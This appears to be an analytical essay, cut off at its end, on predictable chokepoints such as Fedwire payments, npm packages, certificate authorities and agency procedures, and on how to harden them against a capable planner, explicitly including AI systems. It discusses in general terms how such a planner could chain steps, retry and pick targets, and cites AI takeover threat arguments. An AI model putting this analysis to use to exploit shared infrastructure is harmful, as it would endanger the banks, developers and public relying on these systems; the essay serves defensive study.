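# Predictable Chokepoints in Society: Which Are Most Exposed to a Capable Planner, and How to Harden Them

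## Chokepoints, predictability and the four systems examined

A chokepoint is a point that much activity must pass through and that nobody can quickly replace. Modern economies contain many. Banks in the United States send each other large payments through a central bank service. Programmers build on shared code from a few public repositories, web browsers rely on a list of approved organisations to verify websites' identities, and government agencies accept claims and objections through fixed official channels. These arrangements are cheap to run and orderly largely because they treat the same input the same way every time.

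That regularity also helps anyone who wants to misuse them. A planner is any person, group or AI system that chooses actions by forecasting their results several steps ahead, which is easier when responses do not vary. Hardening a system means making it harder to misuse, making misuse quicker to detect, or making the system easier to restore. Defenders cannot harden everything at once, so to decide where to start they need to know which systems a capable planner could most reliably exploit. Damage can also spread well past the first victim. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks, warned in *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018) that fraud through one weakly protected endpoint, such as a single bank's connection to a payment system, could affect the whole system and the broader economy.

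### The basic terms

In a block of flats with one front door and a keypad, the door is a chokepoint because every resident has to use it. Predictability is how reliably the same action on a system produces the same result. It is very high here because the right code opens the door at any hour, whoever types it. Reach is how many people, firms or transactions one compromise or failure affects, in this case perhaps two hundred residents. Recoverability is how much of the harm people can reverse, and how fast. The caretaker can change a leaked code in five minutes, but changing it does not return a bicycle that has already been stolen.

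Each property can change without the others changing. If the landlord replaces the keypad with a porter who knows the residents, a stranger might talk his way in one day and fail the next, so the door becomes less predictable but remains a chokepoint with the same reach. If the landlord instead opens a second entrance, a jammed front door no longer shuts anyone out, so it is no longer a chokepoint, but its keypad is as predictable as before. The same door on a house with three tenants would have a small reach. Insuring the bicycles improves recoverability without changing the door.

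Keypads and payment systems must work predictably to be useful, so predictability is not a defect in itself. Concentration, the share of a system's activity that its few largest participants handle, is a useful warning sign of a chokepoint, but size alone does not make one. A very large supplier would not qualify if its customers could switch to another within the hour.

### How the four systems normally work

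Suppose a company in Ohio owes a supplier in Texas $2 million. The company instructs its bank to pay, and the bank checks the instruction by a security procedure the two have agreed on. The bank then sends an order over the Fedwire Funds Service, the main American wholesale payment system, which banks use to send each other large payments. The Federal Reserve describes the order as an instruction to a Reserve Bank to debit the sending bank's account and credit the receiving bank's. Once the Reserve Bank has processed the transfer, it is final and irrevocable. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier. Fedwire settles more than $4.7 trillion a day on average, according to a 2025 announcement on Business Wire.

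The authority behind the order is one of two things in this chain that can pass without a further check. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a section of New York's commercial code, makes an order that passes the agreed procedure effective as the customer's own "whether or not authorized", provided that certain conditions are met. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, which depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual orders. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written restrictions. If so, the order is generally effective even if the company's treasurer never sent it.

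The other is the payee's identity. Under a companion section, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, the payee's bank may rely on the account number and need not check whether the name matches, so long as it does not actually know of a mismatch. The Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* confirms that Reserve Banks may do the same. A payer, or the payer's bank, can still try to recover misdirected money from the recipient under the law of mistake and restitution, but this is much slower than reversing a ledger entry. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* now lets banks compare the intended payee's name with the account before they pay.

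Software distribution relies on looser trust. Developers download shared code from package registries, which are public stores such as npm and PyPI. A maintainer is someone allowed to publish new versions of a package. When a developer asks for a package by name, npm's installation tool fetches it and the packages it depends on, usually taking the version tagged "latest". Projects often specify a range of versions instead of a single one. A lockfile lists the exact versions from an earlier installation and keeps the project on them as long as they fit the specified ranges.

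A developer who picks one package accepts code from many strangers. An average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages, according to an older estimate cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). The developer assumes that whoever published each new version was entitled to do so and meant well. Registries keep some evidence on the first point. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compared the records of five registries and found that every sampled npm package listed a publishing account, but only 43% had any release with a signed record of the automated process that produced it. The RubyGems records in the comparison listed no publisher. Even good records of how a release was published don't establish whether the maintainer authorised it. When Santos-Grueiro tested a setting that refuses releases with weaker evidence than earlier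 ones, it blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

GitHub has recently reduced some of this automatic trust. Until July 2026, npm by default also ran any installation scripts in a package's dependencies, before the developer had used the code. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that, from version 12, these scripts run only with the developer's explicit permission. The rest of the package still runs when the developer's program calls it. GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update, but it still proposes security fixes immediately.

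A web certificate lets a browser check whether the server it has reached belongs to the address in the browser's bar. The site's operator creates two matching keys, one secret and one public, and applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm which keys belong to which website. The authority tests whether the applicant controls the address, for example by asking for a particular value to appear on the site. It then signs a certificate that ties the address to the public key. When a visitor arrives, the server sends this certificate, and the browser checks that the signature leads back, usually through an intermediate certificate, to an authority on its approved list. The browser also checks the address and the expiry date, and the server has to prove that it holds the secret key. These checks take a fraction of a second, and the visitor notices nothing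 unless one fails.

The browser accepts the authority's finding about who controls the address and does not repeat the test. In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any address, even if the address's owner has never dealt with that authority. A valid certificate does not show that an address's owner is honest, because a swindler can legitimately get one for an address they own.

An administrative procedure is a set process that officials must follow when they receive a filing, claim, comment or request. When someone claims a benefit, an official checks the form against the legal conditions and the agency's records, then issues a decision that the claimant can usually appeal. A United States federal agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers the relevant points and explains the final rule. A court may set the rule aside if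 the agency ignored a serious objection. One good argument can carry more legal weight than a thousand identical letters because comments are not counted as votes.

A filing in proper form automatically takes up an agency's staff time, before anyone knows whether the person named as its author wrote it or exists. Agencies also accept some statements based on a signature and the penalties for lying, because they could not investigate every one. Outcomes are harder to predict where an official has discretion, so the same procedure can be highly predictable at intake and much less so at the point of decision.

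### Denial of service, false instructions and influence

A public comment process can suffer three different harms. First, somebody might send more material than staff can get through in time. This is denial of service, in which a system stops working or becomes too slow to be useful. Second, somebody might file comments in the names of people who never wrote them. This is a false instruction accepted as genuine, like a payment order the customer never gave, a software release the maintainer never approved or a certificate the website's owner never requested. In these cases the system works exactly as designed, but on an input that should never have entered it.

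A real person writing under their own name can influence a decision without overload or forgery, by persuading an official to decide differently or a maintainer to share publishing rights. Much of this persuasion is legitimate, and a comment process exists to invite it. It becomes abuse when it depends on deception, for instance about the evidence or about how many people support a view.

A defence against one of these harms may do nothing about another. A spare data centre keeps payments moving through a power failure, but it would also process a forged order, just as the main one would. Identity checks stop impostors, but they do not prevent a verified person from making a misleading argument.

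### What each kind of evidence can show

If planners try the same action *n* times and it works *s* times, the natural estimate of its predictability is *s*/*n*. Case reports cover only some of the successes and almost never give the number of attempts. Ten reported thefts could come from twelve attempts or ten thousand. A good case report can establish that something is possible, which check failed, how much the victim lost and how much was recovered.

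Even the count of successes is incomplete, because an incident enters a database only after someone detects, reports and records it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) takes this sequence from earlier work by Romanosky. The number of recorded data breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to require notification, so a rising count may partly reflect a change in the law.

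British figures give some idea of the gap. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom-of-information requests to collect the incidents that operators of essential services and digital providers had to report in 2024. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents among 103 reports. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, counted 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods only partly overlap, the Centre also covers organisations outside the regulations, and five of the 30 reports came from a breach at one supplier. The legal definition of an incident matters more for predictability, because it requires an "actual adverse effect" and so excludes attempts that failed harmlessly. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025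 would add events "capable of having" such an effect.

The missing cases are probably not a random sample either. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, with disclosure varying by revenue, industry and type of incident. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) suggests that public records may over-represent attackers outside government who use readily available tools, because sophisticated state operations more often stay secret. If so, the record is thinnest for the most capable planners, who matter most here.

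Statistics can limit this problem but not cure it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting a range for the true effect, which widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. It also describes the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association. For an observed risk ratio *RR* above 1, the E-value is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). If firms that share one supplier appear to suffer twice as many incidents as others, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole difference, some unmeasured factor would have to multiply both the chance of using that supplier and the chance of an incident by at least 3.4. The better remedy is to record near misses, as aviation does through confidential reporting, because the denominator should include failures that someone caught in time.

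Simulations let researchers repeat an event many times and vary one condition at a time, but someone has to decide how the participants behave. A model of a payment failure needs a rule for what the other banks do next, and a wrong rule can produce a precise but incorrect result. Games with human players replace some of those rules with real choices, though the design still shapes what people do. In one game that Reddie and colleagues built, players treated a large unnamed country at the top of the map as Russia. In another game they discuss, the adversary follows a script, which makes results easy to compare but means the adversary can't adapt.

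Outages are real events, so evidence from them needs no such assumptions. Some also serve as natural experiments because they affect some parties and spare similar ones, which lets researchers estimate the effect by comparing the two groups. Outages are also common. In the European Union's figures for 2024, which Ali and Hicks quote, system failures caused 51% of reported incidents and malicious actions 37%. Outages are good evidence of how far a disruption reaches and how long recovery takes, but they show fragility without an adversary. Accidents are not timed for the busiest day of the year or adjusted as engineers respond, and they don't show whether a false instruction would have got through.

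Statutes and technical manuals describe how a system should respond to a given input, which bears directly on predictability, though staff and software do not always follow the rules. Tests of AI agents come closest to supplying the missing *n*, because the experimenters can count every attempt, including the failures. But the experimenters also build the test environment, so a success rate there applies to a real bank or agency only to the extent that the environment resembles it.

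## Theory: which systems can be planned against

Typing a code into a keypad takes one action, but most plans need several in a row. Each action depends on how the last one turned out, so the planner has to predict further ahead and has more chances to be wrong. How much extra intelligence helps with such predictions depends heavily on the system.

### Chaos as a limit on foresight

Some systems defeat long forecasts however clever the forecaster is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue this for an imagined AI with unlimited memory and computing power, which only the laws of physics constrain. It would still have to measure the present in order to predict the future, and no measurement is perfect. In a chaotic system the resulting error grows exponentially. If the error starts at size *e* and grows at rate *λ*, then after time *t* it is *e* × exp(*λt*).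 The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E* that matters to the planner, which happens at

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*e*).

The length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast errors grow on a simplified table where a ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers. A ball slightly off its intended line hits the curved surface at a different point, leaves at the wrong angle and drifts further off on its way to the next bumper. With bumpers 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to miss a bumper altogether. At the same rate, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow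 that large after about five bounces, so making a launcher with that accuracy 100,000 times more precise would extend the prediction by only about seven bounces.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports similarly small gains from added precision, even in a very simple equation where each value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. With a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast held for 49 seconds. Making the starting measurement a million times more precise extended that to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may plan only slightly better than people.

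That conclusion goes too far, because a small advantage in foresight can be worth a lot against an opponent. In the paper's own chess experiment, once a program was examining about half a million positions per move, doubling that number changed its choice only about 5% of the time. But the paper also estimates that a player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

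Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its details do not. After about ten days, weather simulations forecast less accurately than historical averages, which remain useful. Similarly, a plan that requires a particular clerk to overlook a particular form next Tuesday depends on a detailed forecast, but one that requires only a few clerks in a thousand to eventually overlook a form can rely on the average error rate. In some chaotic systems, the statistics also shift unpredictably, so even averages can fail.

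### Planning around chaos

Heninger explains that good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. Heninger still sees a limit on skill, because nobody can play the chaotic part well. But a player can score highly without playing that part, and a planner who is free to choose a target can likewise succeed by avoiding chaotic systems.

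Payment systems and certificate checks are much more like the ramp than the bumpers, because rule-bound systems usually discard the small differences that a chaotic system would amplify. A $2 million payment order either passes the bank's security procedure or fails it. If it passes, the full amount moves, even if it barely passed, and the next stage starts from the same point either way. Forecast errors therefore don't build up from stage to stage as they do from bumper to bumper.

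A planner can also use feedback, watching what happens and correcting course instead of forecasting everything at the start. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains that the corrections have to act on the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies and arrive before the error has grown too large. For weather, that would mean adjusting the intervention daily. For a human brain, it would mean corrections more than once a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the brain, which rules out complete control. The need for feedback also helps defenders, because the planner has to stay in contact with the system and every correction is another event that somebody might notice.

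Other plans need hardly any forecasting. A shopkeeper who stocks both umbrellas and sun cream doesn't need to know next week's weather. Similarly, a planner can choose actions that work under most of the likely responses, giving up some gain for reliability.

The chaos argument rules out one kind of plan. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes a listener's tone in their next conversation, and a long chain of such effects ends in catastrophe. No intelligence could steer that chain, because a chaotic process somewhere along it would swamp the effect of the remark. The objection applies much less to a plan that depends on people following their usual procedure. AI Impacts finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale from neurons to societies, and office routine is presumably towards the regular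 end. How well present AI systems plan in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### How the chance of success falls over several steps

Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must work, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a system where each step works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In a system where each step works 60% of the time, the plan works only 8% of the time. A 1.6-fold difference in how often each step works becomes a roughly tenfold difference for the whole plan.

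Retries narrow the gap. If the planner can repeat each failed step once, a step with a 60% chance of success fails only when both attempts fail, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Each step then works 84% of the time, and the five-step plan works 42% of the time. If half of the first failures alert somebody who stops the plan, each step works 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 72% of the time, and the plan's chance of success drops to 19%.

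| Chance that one attempt works | Five steps, no retries | One retry per step | One retry, but half of first failures end the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 99% | 88% |
| 60% | 8% | 42% | 19% |

Detection hurts the planner most where steps often fail. Few steps fail in a highly predictable system, so an alarm triggered by failed attempts adds little, and defenders have to make a step itself harder. Hardening one step can be enough if the planner can't bypass it. In a five-step plan where each step has a 95% chance of success, cutting one step's chance to 10% lowers the whole plan's chance to about 8%, as does cutting all five to 60%. Randomised checks are one way to lower a step's chance of success.

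Real steps are seldom independent, though. If each step works 95% of the time against careless organisations and 25% of the time against strict ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the average is still 60%. But the five-step plan now succeeds in 39% of cases, because an organisation that is careless at the first step is careless at the rest. A defender who multiplied the averages would get 8%, underestimating the risk about fivefold. Dependence can also work against the planner. If each success makes staff more suspicious, so that the chances run 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%, the average is again 60% but the plan succeeds only about 5% of the time.

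The calculation for retries has the same weakness, because it treats a second attempt as independent of the first. A perfectly predictable system that has rejected an input will reject it again. A retry helps only if conditions have changed or the planner has learned something from the refusal. This is one reason to limit attempts and to reveal little about why one failed.

The number of possible targets also matters. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, a planner who needs one particular bank will probably fail. A planner who would accept any one of 20 similar banks has about an 80% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. They are no longer independent if the first bank to notice an attempt warns the others, which can protect the banks that the planner has not yet approached.

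### Why efficient networks grow hubs

The arithmetic so far covers whether a plan works, but not how much damage it does. The damage depends on how far its effects spread, which depends on how the system's parts connect. Physicists represent such a system as a network of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by links. A hub is a node with far more links than most.

Hubs can form without anyone designing them. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) uses a model in which nodes join a network one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. If a node has *k* links, its chance of receiving a particular new link is *k* divided by the sum of all nodes' link counts, so a node with ten links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single link. Nodes with an early lead therefore tend to extend it,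 and the network ends up with a few hubs and many nodes with one or two links each.

Albert and colleagues then removed nodes from simulated networks and measured the average number of links on the shortest route between any two that remained. In a network with hubs, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average unchanged, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In a comparison network with evenly spread links, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. They repeated the test on a map of the Internet at the time, whose 6,209 nodes each represented a separately run network. Removing 2.5% at random left the average route unchanged, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Removing about 3% in this targeted way broke the map into fragments.

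If this is right, a system's long record of surviving ordinary breakdowns is weak evidence that it would survive a deliberate attack. Accidents mostly strike minor nodes because most nodes are minor, whereas a planner can choose to target the major ones.

Engineers objected that the Internet doesn't look like the model. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) drew several small networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were connected in different patterns. The best-connected nodes held some of these networks together, but in another they were at the edge, where removing one had only local effects. They then examined Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, whose operators published its exact layout. Abilene's core was a sparse mesh of fast routers in 11 cities, and the routers with many links were all at the edge.

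Cost and hardware explain this layout. A router can process only so much traffic, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators have reason to merge local traffic before sending it across the country. When Doyle and colleagues applied realistic router limits, their Abilene-like network carried about 100 times as much traffic as the one built around central hubs, like those in Albert's model.

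The two papers measured different things, which limits how far the second refutes the first. Albert and colleagues mapped connections between whole networks, and Doyle and colleagues mapped individual routers. A company's network can be central even if no single router is. Still, Doyle and colleagues show that counting links is a poor way to find a chokepoint, because a node with many links may matter only locally.

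Researchers also dispute how common the extreme pattern is. Broido and Clauset, in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), tested nearly 1,000 real networks for the distribution of links that Albert's model produces, and found no direct or indirect evidence of it in 43% of them. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replied that the limited size of real networks can hide the pattern, and used a different test to find support for it in many of them. The dispute matters little for choosing what to harden, because a system can rely heavily on three firms without passing either test, and regulators can measure concentration among banks directly.

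### SWIFT and the power to exclude

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science paper on what happens when a government controls a hub, gives economic reasons for hubs that go beyond the physicists' model. A messaging service becomes more useful as more banks join it, and a central system saves each bank from arranging separate connections with all the others. Once many banks have joined, leaving is hard even for a bank that prefers a rival, because the rival is of little use until many other banks move too.

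SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other cross-border payment instructions, grew in this way. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from the bank that became Citibank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and pressed it to open its membership, which made access fairer and also led more institutions to depend on it. By 2016 SWIFT linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

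Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that come from authority over a hub. The first lets a government collect information that passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. SWIFT turned down requests for its records through much of the 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records to trace terrorist financing.

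The second power is the chokepoint effect, in which a government cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. In February 2012 a United States Senate committee adopted language threatening SWIFT with sanctions if it continued to serve Iranian banks. The European Union banned such services in March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. It was complying with authorities that could lawfully instruct it, so nobody had to overload the system or forge a message.

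The banks' disconnection from SWIFT was predictable, but its effect on Iran's policy was much harder to forecast. Iran made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal lifted it, which suggests that the ban hurt. Other sanctions were also in force, so how much of the concession was due to the SWIFT ban cannot be determined from this case.

Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. They thought the United States might have struggled to force the 2012 exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT against united European opposition. But in 2018 Washington threatened sanctions again, and SWIFT removed major Iranian banks despite the European Union's resistance, though it said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. In 2022, after Russia invaded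 Ukraine, the European Union had several Russian banks excluded from SWIFT.

Farrell and Newman see no such point of control in the international oil market, where buyers can turn to many sellers. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that Russia's use of gas pipelines to extract concessions from its neighbours has had mixed results. He suggests that countries hesitate to join a network that a foreign state openly runs, and are more comfortable with one that private firms built and nobody has yet abused. If so, a clean history can help a network become a chokepoint, and is weak evidence that it is safe.

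### Standard forms and tight coupling

A hub lets a planner affect much of a system, but the planner also has to know how the system will respond. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes how governments introduced permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers so that an official in the capital could tax or conscript people without knowing their village. These changes made societies easier to understand from a distance, a quality Scott called legibility. One of his main examples is German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees was profitable and easy to count, but later ones grew poorly and suffered badly from storms and pests, since whatever harmed one tree was likely to harm its neighbours.

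Scott was criticising planners inside government, but a standard form is equally legible to an outsider who wants to misuse it. Someone who learns how one office handles a claim has learned how hundreds do. Standardisation also helps defenders, because an odd payment is easier to spot when normal payments look alike, and a single correction can repair every copy of a process. Scott's remedy was to leave room for practical local knowledge, such as the porter's, though this makes decisions somewhat slower and treatment somewhat less equal.

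In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by two properties that affect how trouble spreads. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so people have no time to intervene. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators do not expect. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

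Tight coupling helps a planner because an action takes effect before anyone can stop it, but complexity makes planning harder because the planner can't foresee the interactions any better than the operators can. Someone who wants a specific result, such as money in a certain account, would do best against a system that is tightly coupled but simple. Complexity offers less protection against someone who only wants disruption, since they may not care which parts fail.

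A Fedwire transfer is tightly coupled by design, because it becomes final as soon as the Reserve Bank processes it. An administrative decision that takes weeks and allows an appeal is much more loosely coupled. Defenders can loosen coupling by adding a delay, as GitHub did when it made its updating tool wait three days before proposing routine releases. The delay gives people time to find a bad release, though it also postpones good ones.

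### How defenders adapt

People change systems once they see somebody exploiting them, but the analysis so far treats the system as fixed. Financial markets are the clearest case. If a trader finds a reliable pattern in prices and profits from it, others copy the trade until the pattern disappears. AI Impacts describes markets as "anti-inductive" for this reason. A successful plan can therefore change how people behave, so that a planner who extrapolates from their past behaviour gets the next prediction wrong.

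Governments adapt to chokepoints in a similar way, but more slowly. China withheld exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. Drezner counts this among the rare cases where China used such leverage successfully, but says doing so weakened China's power to coerce in the long run. Farrell and Newman report that American measures against the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE pushed China to build up its own chip industry, and that the threat to Iranian banks in 2018 led European politicians to discuss creating their own payment channels.

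Adaptation gives more protection when it is faster. If defenders have a 50% chance of closing a weakness after each use, a planner can use it twice on average. If the chance is 5%, the average is 20 times. To close it, defenders have to notice the misuse, trace its cause and have the authority to change the system. A software company may do all this within days, while an agency may have to wait for a legislature to amend the statute that sets its procedure.

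At a chokepoint, defenders usually can't replace the system quickly, so they have to adapt by changing the check that failed. Network research has also moved toward adaptation, and *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) reviews work on early-warning signals and adaptive responses as well as sturdier design. But adaptation usually starts after the first successful attack. If one attack can reach thousands of firms, or move money that nobody can get back, most of the harm may already be done by then.

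## Measured concentration and simulated failures

Payments are the easiest of the four systems to measure, because the Federal Reserve holds a record of every Fedwire transfer. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) uses these records to calculate that five banks send about half of all payment value and ten send more than 60%. The shares have been fairly stable since the 2008 financial crisis. Most other participants send far less. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), an earlier working paper by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, reports that in 2018 the median bank sent less than $1 million a day and the average bank about $500 million.

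The largest banks on Fedwire are central to the network because many of their smaller partners have no direct payment links with one another, so most money that moves between small banks effectively passes through a large one. A large share of payments wouldn't by itself make a bank central. Doyle and colleagues showed the same for Internet routers with many links.

### Packages, certificates, hosting and public offices

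In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured concentration in npm, the JavaScript package registry, by counting how many other packages depend on each one, directly or through a chain of others. In April 2018 npm held 676,539 packages, and the five most depended-on could each affect between 135,000 and 166,000 others. Twenty maintainers, through the packages they could publish, could together reach more than half of the registry. The number of maintainers who could each reach more than 10,000 packages grew from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018.

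These figures are eight years old, and they give a package that nobody uses the same weight as one that millions use. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) examines PyPI, the main registry for the Python language. The study gave each of 718,750 packages a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its recent activity. It then simulated moving a package's score to the top or bottom of the scale and calculated how much this affected the packages that depend on it. 730 packages, or 0.1% of the registry, accounted for about 80% of the total effect.

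That calculation concerns neglect, and a malicious release might spread differently. The ranking also depends on the method. When Tsakpinis and colleagues ranked packages by PageRank, a standard measure of a node's importance in a network, only 425 of the top 730 were also in the top 730 under the other method. Both methods find heavy concentration, but a defender who protected only one list would miss about 300 packages on the other.

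A single flaw can spread widely through these dependencies. In *Original Sin of npm* (2026), one serious flaw affected 24,882 packages, about 11% of those in the study. Some of them may not have been in danger, because a program can depend on a flawed package without running the flawed part.

Registries also differ in how many indirect dependencies each directly chosen package brings in. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. Projects on Maven, the main registry for Java, had on average 24.7 indirect dependencies for each package they chose directly, against 4.3 on npm. Arafat concludes that Java projects may need more auditing than previously assumed. But npm projects choose far more packages directly, so the totals were nearly equal, at 80 packages per project on Maven and 84 on npm, compared with ten on PyPI.

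Certificate authorities are more concentrated than banks, at least by number of customers. On 10 September 2026, the largest authority served 67.5% of the websites whose authority the surveyors could identify, the second 21.8% and the third 4.9%, according to W3Techs' *Usage of SSL certificate authorities broken down by DNS server providers* (2026). The largest authority's share was up from 63.9% the previous November, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* (2025).

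Counting websites gives a hobbyist's blog the same weight as a national tax office. Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis* compares two other measures from June 2025. The authority that had issued the most certificates, 46.1% of the total, ranked only third by how often the Firefox browser relied on it. Firefox has less than 3% of the browser market, so its users may not be typical, but the difference in rank suggests that the biggest issuer serves many sites with few visitors.

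These shares are of little use for judging the risk of a false certificate, because browsers trust the smallest approved authority as much as the largest. Market share matters more when an authority breaks down, but certificates it has already issued keep working until they expire, which gives websites some time to switch. The largest authority may therefore be less of a chokepoint than you would expect from its two-thirds share, if the others could take on its customers quickly enough.

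Cloud hosting, in which firms rent computing power from a provider's data centres, is also concentrated, though the evidence is less exact. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) cites research on how market pressures push independent website operators towards shared hosting firms, and measurements in which a few cloud companies handled a disproportionate share of the lookups that convert web addresses into numeric ones. In finance, about a third of businesses were buying data and computing services from cloud providers by 2020, according to Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*.

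Administrative procedures have no comparable measure. A person claiming a benefit usually has to apply to one particular agency, so that agency handles 100% of those claims by law, whether it is well or badly protected. A count of how many claims depend on one computer system or one small team would be more useful, but no standard count exists.

### What happens when a large bank stops paying

Eisenbach and colleagues built a model from the Fedwire records for 2018 to estimate what would happen to everyone else if a bank stopped sending payments, which the bank's share of payments doesn't measure. They assumed that a cyberattack had already prevented one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a whole day.

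Banks pay each other from reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the Federal Reserve, and they rely on incoming payments to help fund outgoing ones. In the model, the disabled bank can't send money, but Fedwire credits its account whether or not its computers are working, so the money it receives stays there.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several large banks stopped operating. Money and Banking explains that money collected in their accounts, and the Federal Reserve had to add large amounts of new reserves to make up for it. At the time, banks held about $13 billion in reserves overnight and sent more than $1.6 trillion a day, so each dollar changed hands about 125 times a day. Banks had much more slack by 2018, when they held around $2 trillion in reserves and sent about $2.85 trillion a day, so each dollar moved only about 1.4 times.

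The model works through one real day at a time. The researchers removed the stricken bank's outgoing payments from the record, left every other payment in place and recalculated each bank's reserves at the end of the day. They called a bank impaired if its reserves fell below

*b* = *r* − 2*σ*,

where *r* is the bank's average end-of-day balance over the previous 30 days and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that balance usually varies. Suppose a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion and *σ* is $1 billion. Its threshold is then $8 billion. If it fails to receive $3 billion that it was expecting from the stricken bank, it ends the day with $7 billion and counts as impaired.

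The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the five banks on every business day of the year. On average, only 6% of institutions became impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the bank that was hit. Their share of assets was so high because the largest banks send so much of their money to each other. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the final journal version, lowered the average to 31% of the network, which is the estimate to use.

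A bank counts as impaired when its shortage of money is well outside its normal range, enough that its managers would probably start to worry. The bank in the example is impaired but still has $7 billion and may be able to pay everyone it owes.

The researchers also simulated banks hoarding money, since worried managers might hold back payments. In this version, each bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they did at any minute of 2018. Its partners then receive less than they expected, and some of them stop paying too. Hoarding adds little to the share of impaired banks, because it protects the bank that does it at the expense of others. It affects payments much more, and the total value of those not made can exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the American economy.

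Comparing the missing payments with output can mislead, because Fedwire payments aren't output and the same money can pass through several accounts in a day. Most of the missing payments by value were transfers between banks, which may be easier to handle through backup arrangements than customer payments. Hoarding by banks other than the stricken one held back payments worth about three-quarters of a day's output on average.

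The worst average result came from the simulated failure of a service provider, an outside firm that runs technology for several institutions at once. The researchers used regulators' customer lists to model one provider that served a number of large and medium-sized banks. When it failed, banks with 60% of all assets became impaired. That figure seems to include the provider's own customers, whereas the 38% excludes the stricken bank, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a regulator who looked only at payment shares would miss the provider, because it would not appear in any table of the largest Fedwire senders.

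### A longer outage in a worse month

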